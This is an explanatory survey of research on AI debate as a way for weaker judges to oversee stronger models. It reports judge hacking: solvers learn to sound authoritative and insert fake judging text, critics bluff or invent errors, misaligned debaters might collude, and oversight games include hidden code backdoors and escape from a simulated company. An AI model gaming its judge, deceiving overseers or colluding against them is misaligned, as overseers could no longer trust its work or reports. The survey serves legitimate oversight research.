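Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers often replace the human judge with an AI model that is weaker than the debaters. In the October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, people gave 507 verdicts and AI judges gave more than 75,000. Using AI judges also lets researchers choose the size of the capability gap and show the same debate to several judges. The results matter in their own right, because developers already use AI judges to score models in training.

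An AI judge is an imperfect substitute for a person. Carro and colleagues found that debate made people more accurate but had mixed effects on AI judges. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues suspected that this kind of judging is unfamiliar to models, whose training mostly prepares them to answer questions directly, and that their Gemini judges favoured arguments by other Gemini models. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared AI and human ratings of debate speeches. Some models agreed with the human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, but strong models tended to give lower scores than people did.

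Rahman and colleagues tested GPT-4o and a small Qwen model as judges of claims about COVID-19 and the climate. As with human judges, a consultant made both models more accurate when it argued for the truth and much less accurate when it didn't, while their accuracy after debate was steadier.

### When the judge can already see the evidence

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on nine sets of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants, and the four judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. In three of the sets, only the debaters and consultants could read the article that contained the answer. In the other six, which covered mathematics, science, logic, general knowledge and questions with images, the judge had the same information as the debaters and consultants.

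Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but not always more accurate than when they answered questions directly. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma, though judges did better still if they read the article. On the text questions with nothing hidden, debate made Gemma less accurate and GPT-3.5 more accurate (p = 0.037), and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1). Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, also did worse after debate.

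Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative, since Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger AI to learn from. The results for those two judges suggest that debate helps a little or not at all. A single p-value of 0.037 is also weak evidence when several comparisons were made.

The judges' mistakes help explain this. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic puzzles that the strongest judge got wrong, and in 11 of them the judge had made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to take this into account.

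These models are now far behind the best ones, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The study also tested whether it matters who chooses the advisor's side. The answer affects how to interpret later experiments.

### Assigned and chosen sides

Suppose a judge accepts whatever answer a consultant argues for 80% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the consultant is assigned the right answer on half the questions, the judge is right 50% of the time. In open consultancy, with a consultant that chooses the right answer on 90% of questions, the same judge is right 74% of the time without being any better at catching errors.

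Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one AI defends the answer it would have chosen and the other has to oppose it. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept the consultant's choice when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected many more of the wrong choices but also a few more of the right ones.

When nothing was hidden, the two effects roughly cancelled out in overall accuracy. For example, with the 90% accurate AI, a judge that accepts 76% of right choices and 50% of wrong ones would be right 73% of the time, almost the same as the 74% above. But it would accept 50% of the wrong choices instead of 80%. On the questions with hidden articles, open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy.

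### Five pairs of models

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues went further and let both AIs choose their positions. One AI, the proposer, solves a problem. A critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether it agrees and explains why. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker judge labels the solution right or wrong. Both AIs can win if the solution is right and the critic agrees, so this debate doesn't require a loser. The baseline is open consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

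The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. The researchers used 976 programming problems, with hidden tests to check which programs worked, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The solver of each puzzle must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and then produce exactly the right new grid.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Problems each model solved alone | Change in macro-F1 with debate (95% interval) |
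|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

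Macro-F1 is the average of the judge's separate scores on right and wrong solutions. If *R* is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, *W* the number of wrong ones it rejects, and *E* its total number of mistakes, the two scores are

2*R*/(2*R* + *E*) and 2*W*/(2*W* + *E*).

In the larger Qwen pair, about 74 of every 100 programs were right and 26 were wrong. After consultancy, the judge accepted about 70 of the right programs but rejected only 10 of the wrong ones, making 19.5 mistakes. Its F1 scores were about 88% for right programs and 51% for wrong ones, and their average, macro-F1, was about 70%. After debate, it still accepted about 70 right programs but rejected almost 18 wrong ones, and its mistakes fell to about 12. The F1 scores rose to 92% and 74%, and macro-F1 rose to 83%. Macro-F1 rose by about 13 points and accuracy by only about seven, because macro-F1 gives extra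 weight to the rarer wrong programs.

On all three successful pairs, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions after debate and rejected hardly any more correct ones. Extra argument alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. When Elasky and colleagues gave the two Qwen judges on the code task a second independent consultant instead of a critic, one did no better than with a single consultant and the other did worse.

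The size of the gain is less certain. The larger Qwen judge was originally told to be sceptical of the proposer's defence, which made it less accurate when there was no critic. With simpler instructions, debate's advantage fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, and Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 the more reliable figure for that pair. With the original instructions but a judge as large as the critic, the advantage was 3.3 points. With both changes, it was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. The advantage shrank because scores after consultancy rose from 69% to 82%, while scores after debate stayed at 83–85%.

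### What the critic and the judge must do

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is from the solution alone, and the judge must check the criticism for itself.

In the larger Qwen pair, the judge scored 66% when it saw only the solution, while the critic's decisions to agree or disagree work out to about 86%. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was at most very slightly better than the judge. All five critics were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone isn't enough for debate to help.

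The researchers had Claude Opus read a selection of the transcripts for signs that the judges did their own checking, such as tracing the program with a new input. The judges in the successful pairs had done some checking in 91–100% of their correct verdicts after debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. Both seem to have checked less because they had the critic's opinion. No person checked Claude's labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

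Both conditions held in the three successful pairs, and neither held in the other two. With only five pairs, the experiment can't show whether either condition would be enough on its own. The successful pairs were also the most capable, which could partly explain their success.

The successes are also limited evidence about protection. In the successful pairs, the judges that saw a critic scored within three points of the critic, so adopting the critic's opinion would have worked about as well as judging. Relying on the critic is fine if it is honest, and these critics were free to agree with the solution and weren't trained to mislead a judge. But an independent judge is most valuable when the critic might be lying, and this experiment didn't test that case.

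The critics also made honest mistakes. Most were missed flaws, but on code the critics also rejected correct solutions in 3–11% of all cases, depending on the pair. Often they had traced the program incorrectly, and an incorrect trace can look convincing to a judge that isn't running the program.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* has a similar limit. It reports that judges were right 62.1% of the time when two AIs worked together to resolve their disagreement, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. The questions were expert-level, and no text was hidden from the judges. But the method relies on both AIs being honest, so the result doesn't cover cases where one is lying.

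### A criticism the judge checked and one it didn't

In one of the programming problems, the program has to build a tree, a branching structure that starts from a single point called the root. The program receives the number of points, *n*, and a target total, *s*. Each point's subtree consists of that point and everything below it, and the subtree sizes must add up to *s*. If no such tree exists, the program has to report that.

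The smallest possible total comes from attaching every other point directly to the root. The root's subtree then contains all *n* points, and each of the other *n* − 1 points has a subtree of size 1, so the total is

*n* + (*n* − 1) = 2*n* − 1.

The proposer's program rejected a target only if *s* was less than *n*, so it let through some impossible targets. Without a critic, the judge accepted the program after tracing the problem's examples and one trivial case, all of which worked. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the smallest total is 2*n* − 1. The judge worked this out for itself and then tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The smallest possible total for three points is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the program should have reported that no tree exists. Instead, it built a tree with a total of 5, and the judge rejected the program.

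The critic had reduced a question about the whole program to a small piece of arithmetic, so the judge didn't have to solve the problem. Debate was originally intended to work roughly this way.

The gpt-oss judge got an even easier check wrong. The problem was to find how many points on a grid must be blocked for a given size *n*. When *n* is 0, only the centre has to be blocked, so the answer is 1. The proposer's three-line program set *m* to 1, doubled *m* while it was less than *n*, and printed 4*m*. When *n* is 0, no doubling happens, so the program prints 4 instead of 1.

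The critic correctly said that the program failed at *n* = 0, but wrongly predicted that it would print 0. The judge responded with a table of checks, in which it invented a special rule that made the program print 1 for *n* = 0. It accepted the program with 99% confidence, although reading the program's three lines would have settled whether it failed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe this in *When does debate help a weak judge?* as treating the critic's words as testimony to reconcile instead of a claim to check.

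### Why rebuttals added nothing

Elasky and colleagues also ran debates that ended after the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict as in the full debate 94–99% of the time, and their scores did not differ significantly. Further speeches changed little once the critic had made a good objection and the judge had checked it.

The kind of task probably matters here. A program is wrong if it fails on even one input, so a critic can refute it by naming that input. In theory, longer debates help with claims that mix "there is" with "for every", such as a forced win in chess, where each reply raises a new question. These programming problems rarely need that back-and-forth.

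In the two unsuccessful pairs, the judges did more checking when the debate included rebuttals. The share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done some checking rose from 16% to 31% for gpt-oss and from 25% to 53% for the smallest Qwen judge. Even so, debate gave neither judge a clear advantage over consultancy. Adding rebuttals made the smallest Qwen judge switch from rejecting a solution to accepting it 104 times and from accepting to rejecting 28 times, but its score did not improve. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three. None of these debaters had been trained on debates, and AIs that had been might make better use of the later rounds.

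A single criticism can also mislead when the answer key is wrong. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges accepted 90% of wrong solutions after debate, compared with 30% when they saw the solution alone. The researchers traced this to faulty tasks. One task's instructions called for a list of dates from a start date to an end date, including both, but its tests required one day fewer. A judge who sensibly accepted a program that followed the instructions would be marked wrong. Their review flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks.

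### How much does the capability gap matter?

To estimate how oversight success changes with the gap, Engels and colleagues had AI models play four games against each other. They gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as the opponent trying to defeat oversight. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

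They then compared these ratings with each model's general strength, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. By the formula above, a model rated 400 points higher should win about 91% of the time.

The main results concern nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The gap between models is smaller at each step, but every step has to succeed. Two steps that each work 80% of the time would both succeed only 64% of the time. The table gives estimates for a total gap of 400 points, using the number of steps that works best.

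| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is telling the truth | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with other players to find a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's lead over the other games comes mostly from its rules. A judge that picks a side at random wins half of its debates, while random play almost never wins the other games. At a gap of 400 points, the estimated win rate for debate is less than two percentage points above the 50% expected from chance.

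The trends behind the estimates are more encouraging for debate. On a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions, models with greater general capability were better judges but no more successful as debaters. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the side hiding the back door more than the side looking for it, but this was because stronger models more often produced a back door that worked. Their working back doors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

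The 400-point figures are also extrapolations. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, and the debate ratings came from 20 questions in each of four sets. Engels and colleagues assumed that the trends continue in a straight line, and they instructed the opponents to cheat instead of training them to. The estimates are more useful for comparing trends than for predicting how often a real judge would succeed.

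### Is judge accuracy the right measure?

Most of these experiments measure the judge's accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that accuracy is the wrong measure if the aim is to reward honesty. Their main example is OpenTrust, a protocol in which the advisor chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge that always believed it would be right just as often. OpenTrust would therefore beat most protocols on accuracy, even though it involves no oversight.

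They propose measuring how much more an advisor earns by telling the truth. The experimenters have the same advisor argue for the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in another. If *a* is the probability the judge gives to the right answer after hearing the advisor argue for it, and *b* is the probability it gives to the wrong answer after hearing the advisor argue for that, the agent score difference is

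log *a* − log *b*.

For OpenTrust, *a* and *b* are both 1, so the difference is zero and the advisor gains nothing by being honest. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29.

When identical AIs debate simultaneously, both runs produce the same transcript, because one AI argues for each side either way. The judge's probabilities for the two answers then add up to 1, so *b* is 1 − *a*. A judge that gives the truth a probability of 0.7 produces a difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In this kind of debate, a more accurate judge always means a larger reward for honesty.

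Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 100 school mathematics problems, using a version of the score that simplifies to 2(*a* − *b*). The gap between *a* and *b* was 68–71 percentage points in debate, 62 when the judge ignored the advisor, 61 when it read a single one-sided argument, and only 14–18 in consultancy. The researchers conclude that questioning a consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants' instructions also differed, telling them that their sole goal was to convince the judge, and this may explain part of the drop.

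Their objection does less damage to the earlier results than it might seem. When experimenters assign a consultant the right side half the time, the judge's average accuracy is

½ + (*a* − *b*)/2.

The same formula holds for a simultaneous debate, so ranking debate and assigned consultancy by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by the version of the score used in the test. Kenton and colleagues' finding that debate beats assigned consultancy still holds, although assigned consultancy remains a weak baseline.

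The objection matters much more when advisors choose their own sides, because accuracy then depends on how often today's models are right. Elasky and colleagues partly avoid this by using macro-F1, which penalises a judge for accepting everything. Their counts can also be used to compare the share of correct solutions the judge accepted with the share of incorrect ones. For the larger Qwen pair, the gap between these shares was about 34 percentage points after consultancy and 62 after debate. For gpt-oss, it barely changed, from 51 to 53. Debate's success with the larger Qwen pair and its failure with gpt-oss therefore appear on both measures.

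However, these figures measure only the proposer's reward for being right when its critic behaves as current models do. The benchmark would also require a run with a critic that tries to mislead, which Elasky and colleagues don't have. Even in that run, the critic would be an ordinary model told to lie, and the score would be an average. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also recording a protocol's worst result, since an AI might need to get only one piece of vulnerable code past its judge.

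## Does debate still work when AIs are trained to win?

Most experiments with AI debaters used models that had not been trained to persuade their judge. Such training can make a rare trick common, even if nobody intends this or knows that the trick exists. Suppose that in one answer out of 1,000, an advisor uses a trick that fools the judge. In a one-off test, the trick barely affects the results. But if each round of training doubles the odds that the advisor uses it, the trick will appear in about half of all answers after ten rounds and in 99.9% after twenty.

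*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested training against a judge without an opponent. A small model answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and was trained on those verdicts. It had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but only about 20% were correct, roughly the same as before. When Zhou repeated the training with correct answers as the reward, accuracy rose slightly and the judge overrated the answers no more than it had at the start, so the problem came from using the judge's verdicts as the reward, not from the training method.

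There is a limit to how large this gap can get. If the model is right with probability *p*, and the judge accepts a share *a* of right answers and *b* of wrong ones, then the acceptance rate exceeds the accuracy by

(1 − *p*)*b* − *p*(1 − *a*),

which can't be more than 1 − *p*. With accuracy near 20%, the gap could reach about 80 points, and it did reach 73.5. When the model reasoned step by step and got about 84% right, the gap could be at most 16 points and was 8.6. A judge's weaknesses therefore do most damage on tasks that the AI usually gets wrong.

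Adding judges didn't solve the problem. Zhou showed the answers to models from three families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three approved it. They still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before the last round of training. Making the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the model's worked much better. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when Zhou only told it to redo the calculation. But this worked only because the judge could solve the problems. Debate is meant for problems the judge can't solve, and a judge that accepts only answers matching its own can't reward an advisor for solving those.

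### Early attempts

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, described an early attempt to train debaters by having them play against copies of themselves. According to Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, that attempt did not significantly improve judge accuracy, and theirs was the first to do so.

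The experiment used the same collection of long stories as many of the experiments with human judges. The debaters, copies of a small Llama model, could read the story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, saw only their arguments and quotations. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and training made it more likely to write the one that left the judge more confident in that side. The training raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points on 433 questions. Training consultants in the same way raised the share of verdicts they won from 36% to about half, but didn't make the judge more accurate.

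The debaters and consultants learned different habits in training. By the end, the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as at the start. The consultants seemed to quote less, and almost everything they quoted in their second speech repeated quotes from their first. Debaters who did well with the trained judge also did well with GPT-4o, which was not used in training. This link was much weaker for consultants, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on one particular judge.

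However, the debaters' replies to each other added very little to the judges' accuracy. Averaged over training, judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% when they read two consultants side by side, neither of whom had seen the other's case. Debates without rebuttals worked just as well. Arnesen and colleagues think the opponent helped mainly by giving the judge a second set of evidence and by making tricks less rewarding during training. The judge was also a more capable model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story.

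### Training a solver and a critic together

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment without hidden text. A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to solve competition mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the test problems. The model in training began slightly below that and soon overtook the judge.

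In the version without an opponent, the model wrote a solution and was rewarded if the judge thought the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short objection before the judge decided. Both roles could reason privately before writing. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in a role's favour. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

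The researchers wanted to imitate tasks that have no answer key, so they used the correct answers only for measurement. They also trained a separate model with the correct answers as its reward, to estimate how much improvement was possible.

Without a critic, accuracy rose for a while and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The solver learned to sound authoritative, skip difficult steps, and add text made to look like part of the judging process. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained this fake judging text. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments became more superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

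With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as they had been at the start for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for the model trained on correct answers. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the difference that a weak judge made.

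The two-point gain is small and rests on four training runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but they say this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy under debate stayed near its peak. A developer with an answer key could stop the ordinary training at 72.6% accuracy, but without one would see only the reward, which was still rising as the model got worse.

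It is harder to say how much the critic delayed the hacking because the debating model also learned more slowly. To keep the two roles stable, the researchers trained it with steps a quarter of the usual size, and only about half of its practice went into writing solutions. This alone might have delayed the hacking. Slower learning is less likely to explain the difference in what the solvers learned, since the one that faced a critic still took shortcuts but didn't develop the same range of tricks.

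The experiment also suggests why judge hacking spreads so easily. A model rewarded for correct answers got much more reward on its training problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller when a judge gave the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a model can exploit a weakness in the judge on almost any problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. A model might therefore learn to use a trick everywhere after it works on a few problems.

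Two simpler remedies without a critic did not stop the hacking. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one made the hacking start sooner. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps gave the judge less to check at a time, but it lowered peak accuracy and led to worse hacking in the end.

### A weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then handicapped the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve the problems itself. Hacking began sooner than with the normal judge, both without a critic and with a critic but no rebuttal. A critic still helped, especially when the solver could also write a rebuttal. With both a critic and a rebuttal, the handicapped judge started out less reliable than the normal judge with a critic, but it got worse at about the same rate, and the solver was nearly as accurate.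 Rebuttals had made no difference with the normal judge, probably because it was already performing well.

The rebuttals helped even though the critic often bluffed and the solver answered with more emphatic language and accusations of its own. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading both sides, and the solver's original solutions improved. Kenton and colleagues call this only tentative support for longer debates.

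Handicapping the judge lowers its skill and widens the gap between it and the solver, so this result doesn't show which of these matters. Wang tried to separate them in October 2026 by pairing models and judges of different sizes, without any critics. If the gap determines how soon a model fools its judge, a model should take longer to fool a much more skilled judge than a slightly more skilled one.

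In the clearest comparison, the model with the larger size gap to overcome learned to mislead its judge faster. A model with half a billion parameters, facing a judge six times its size, took only about 26 training steps to halve the judge's rate of rejecting wrong answers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, facing a judge about five times its size, took about 90. The larger model's judge was the better one, which suggests that the judge's own skill matters more than the size gap. A second comparison suggested the same.

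Across all 12 pairings, judges that started out more skilled tended to lose less of their ability to reject wrong answers, a fairly strong correlation (−0.69). The correlation between the gap and this loss was weaker (−0.30) and could easily have been chance, but initial skill and the gap overlap too much to show which predicts the loss better. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it could solve about as many problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are much weaker than the models they judge.

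A judge's size did not reliably predict how well it would keep rejecting wrong answers. Facing the same small model, three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters lost 37%, 67% and 85% of their initial ability to do so. The Qwen judge lost the least and the OLMo judge the most. A developer choosing a judge would learn more by training a small model against each candidate than by comparing their sizes.

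### AIs told to mislead

In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy was very low at first, and it sometimes revealed its instructions in the solution. During training it learned to ignore them, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. It eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as a solver with ordinary instructions, and its accuracy again held up better with a critic.

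They also tried this with the handicapped judge, and in one version told the critic to mislead the judge as well. The solver still reached about the same accuracy as in an ordinary debate. But the critic invented errors throughout training, and the judge often believed it.

This result is encouraging, but the researchers acknowledge that the test is mild. An instruction to give wrong answers is easy to unlearn because following it reduces the model's reward. A model with a hidden aim could solve every practice problem correctly, earn full reward and keep the aim. In their summary, the researchers add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs are trying as hard as they can to win, and that AIs that were already misaligned could easily cooperate to fool the judge.

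### When the critic learns to exploit the judge

The good results depended on a word limit for the critic. Kenton and colleagues set it at 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalised the critic for exceeding it. In early experiments without a limit, the critic's objections grew longer and longer because length tended to sway the judge. Soon the critic was winning on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues now think that debate training will lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the players.

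The critic has a built-in advantage because it can tailor its objection to the solution it has read, while the solver must write a solution that survives any objection. Even with a word limit, the critic learned to use capital letters, bold type and claims of catastrophic flaws. It was told to confirm correct solutions and often did early in training, but it received more reward for attacking them and eventually almost stopped conceding.

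Training can still work with a dishonest critic, as long as right solutions do better than wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues plan to discard the critic after training and keep only the model's first answer. They compare the critic to a highly motivated lawyer, who makes the strongest case available whatever the truth. Suppose the critic gets the judge to reject 60% of right solutions and 90% of wrong ones. The solver loses most of its debates, but a right solution is still four times as likely to win as a wrong one, so training favours right solutions. If the critic wins every time, neither kind of solution is rewarded, and the solver has no reason to prefer either.

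Another team's experiment, also from 2026, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, seems to fall between these two cases. The solver became more accurate during training, and when the judge was weak, it did better with a critic than without one. But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In longer debates, the critic sometimes began by agreeing with the solution and then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

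| | Gemini experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Solver and critic | Similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B |
| Weak judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Competition maths with room to improve | Easier competition maths, mostly mastered at the start |
| Length of each critique | Up to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens (very roughly 575 words) |
| Solver's accuracy with a critic | Rose, then held steady | Rose |
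| Judge's reliability with a critic | Mostly held steady | Fell sharply in the longer debates |

Several of these differences could explain why the second judge did so much worse. Kenton and colleagues point to the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, so the other team limited how much it could write to leave room for improvement. When most solutions are correct, a critic also has few real errors to find and more reason to invent some. The word limit seems at least as important, since the Gemini critic took over in much the same way when it had no limit. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, and the main results for the Qwen model come from a single run of each version.

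A word limit is also crude, because it can block useful explanations along with empty rhetoric. An AI that finds a subtle flaw in forty thousand lines of billing code may need more than 150 words to explain it to the manager. Other possible remedies include penalising critics when the solver can show that an objection is false, and having both sides submit their final statements at the same time. There is not yet much evidence that either works.

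Kenton and colleagues tried rewarding the critic for being right, using the correct answers. It learned fairly well when it only had to say whether a solution was right, but slowly when it had to persuade the judge to give the correct verdict. The judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict, or its verdicts may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from, but in either case the critic's knowledge was not the main obstacle.

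### Does the critic need training at all?

In the original proposal, both AIs improve together, so an AI that learns a new deception faces a better opponent. But one experiment suggests that an untrained critic may be enough. Instead of training the AIs, it used best-of-N selection, a cheaper method that generates many outputs and keeps the one that scores best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 criticisms of each solution and, in some versions, 20 rebuttals to each criticism. A weaker Qwen model judged the results. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the solver, the critic or both picked their best output from about ten attempts.

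On programming problems, choosing the solution the judge liked best made the results less accurate, which is judge hacking on a small scale. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this. Letting the critic choose its best attempt as well made almost no further difference on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. Rebuttals improved accuracy on the programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

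The main tests covered only 28 problems, though another 30 chosen at random showed the same general trends. Selection is also a much weaker test than training, because choosing the best of ten attempts can make any given trick at most ten times as common. It doesn't produce tricks that the model would never have tried, and a trick that succeeds on one problem doesn't become more likely on the next. An untrained critic might cope with the best of ten attempts and still fail against a solver trained for thousands of rounds.

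Evidence from actual training suggests the opposite. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, training a solver with a fixed critic worked no better than training it with no critic. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, trained a writer and a critic together on factual text and computer code, and also found that a critic that kept learning worked better than a fixed one. However, their method verifies some of the output, so the critic had less opportunity to win by bluffing.

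More sophisticated protocols may be harder to train. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to defeat obfuscated arguments. The researchers trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about long stories, and updated the estimator five times as often as the prover so that it could keep up. The AIs either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing useful.

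Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives in theory don't guarantee that an AI will learn to follow them, and that a lack of scale isn't the only reason. The general point is sound, because a proof that honesty is the best strategy doesn't show that training will find it. But their models were so small that the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about models that can follow the rules reliably.

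### Stopping short of the most persuasive answer

Another way to reduce judge hacking is to search less hard for whatever the judge likes. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents one such method, Jessica Taylor's quantilization. As an example of searching too hard, it describes an AI that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, even if this causes a crash. Kosoy later used quantilization to choose an advisor's questions.

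A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction *q* of some source of ordinary outputs, such as the messages a person might write. Each output in that fraction becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, and the rest are never picked. The chance of a harmful output can therefore rise by a factor of at most 1/*q*, even if nobody knows how to recognise the harm.

When the AI picks from the top 1%, the rate of manipulative messages can rise by a factor of at most 100, so one in a million can become at most one in 10,000. The rate gets that high only if every manipulative message scores in the top 1%. This limit would not apply to an AI that always sent the message the judge scored highest. If that message were manipulative, the AI would send it every time.

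The AI also gives up the very best honest messages, and the protection weakens with use. An advisor that sends 10,000 messages could still send one manipulative message on average, and one may be enough to get a bad billing system approved. Most importantly, the ordinary outputs have to be safe to begin with. If the model that produces them already misleads people once in every hundred messages, the top 1% could all be misleading.

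### Debate and consultancy at different strengths

In 2026, researchers used quantilization to test how debate and consultancy change as the AIs try harder to win. They updated the 2018 game in which AIs reveal parts of a picture. They divided each picture into 36 squares, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only four of them. In consultancy, one AI gave an answer about what the picture showed and chose all four squares. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four to make the first AI's answer look wrong. The pictures came from three collections, one of digits, one of clothes, and one of animals and vehicles. Each collection also had a second version with the simplest visual clues removed.

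At the weakest setting, the AIs chose squares completely at random. The first AI then named the answer the judge would favour on average across all 58,905 possible choices of four squares. This is the same as averaging the opinions of an ensemble of judges that each see a different part of the picture.

At the strongest setting, the AIs always chose the best squares for their side. The consultant's answers became less accurate as it got stronger, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points depending on the set. Debate held up much better, ending between 4.0 points below the ensemble and 1.8 points above it. At the strongest setting, debate beat consultancy on all six sets.

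But even at the best setting for two equally strong debaters, debate beat the ensemble by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six sets. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by stopping the first AI from showing the rare combinations of squares that fooled the judge. It did very little to help the judge see more than it could have by averaging many random views.

Another part of the experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained new judges on the squares that AIs chose in each game, using the true labels, and let them see the first AI's answer. These judges learned to believe that answer most of the time and to trust it less when the squares contradicted it. On ordinary digits, they were 94.4% accurate with consultancy and 88.3% to 94.1% accurate with the various forms of debate, so adding an opponent did not improve accuracy once a judge had learned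 how a consultant might mislead it.

The game favors the ensemble more than many tasks would, because a few random squares often give a fair idea of the whole picture. Evidence in other tasks can be much more concentrated. If a thousand colleagues each read a few random lines of the billing code, nearly all of them would see nothing wrong, and their average opinion would be to approve it even if one of them had read the lines containing the back door. The debaters in the game also could only choose what the judge saw, and couldn't explain anything or do any of its reasoning for it. A critic helping someone who can open every file but not understand the contents would mostly have to do that reasoning.

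## What else must hold before debate can show an AI is safe?

Even if debate training works in experiments, a developer still has to decide whether a particular system is safe for a particular job. The developer can justify that decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published in May 2025 by Marie Buhl and three colleagues at UK AISI, outlines what such an argument might look like for an AI trained by debate. They say the argument isn't strong with current techniques, but it helps show what is missing.

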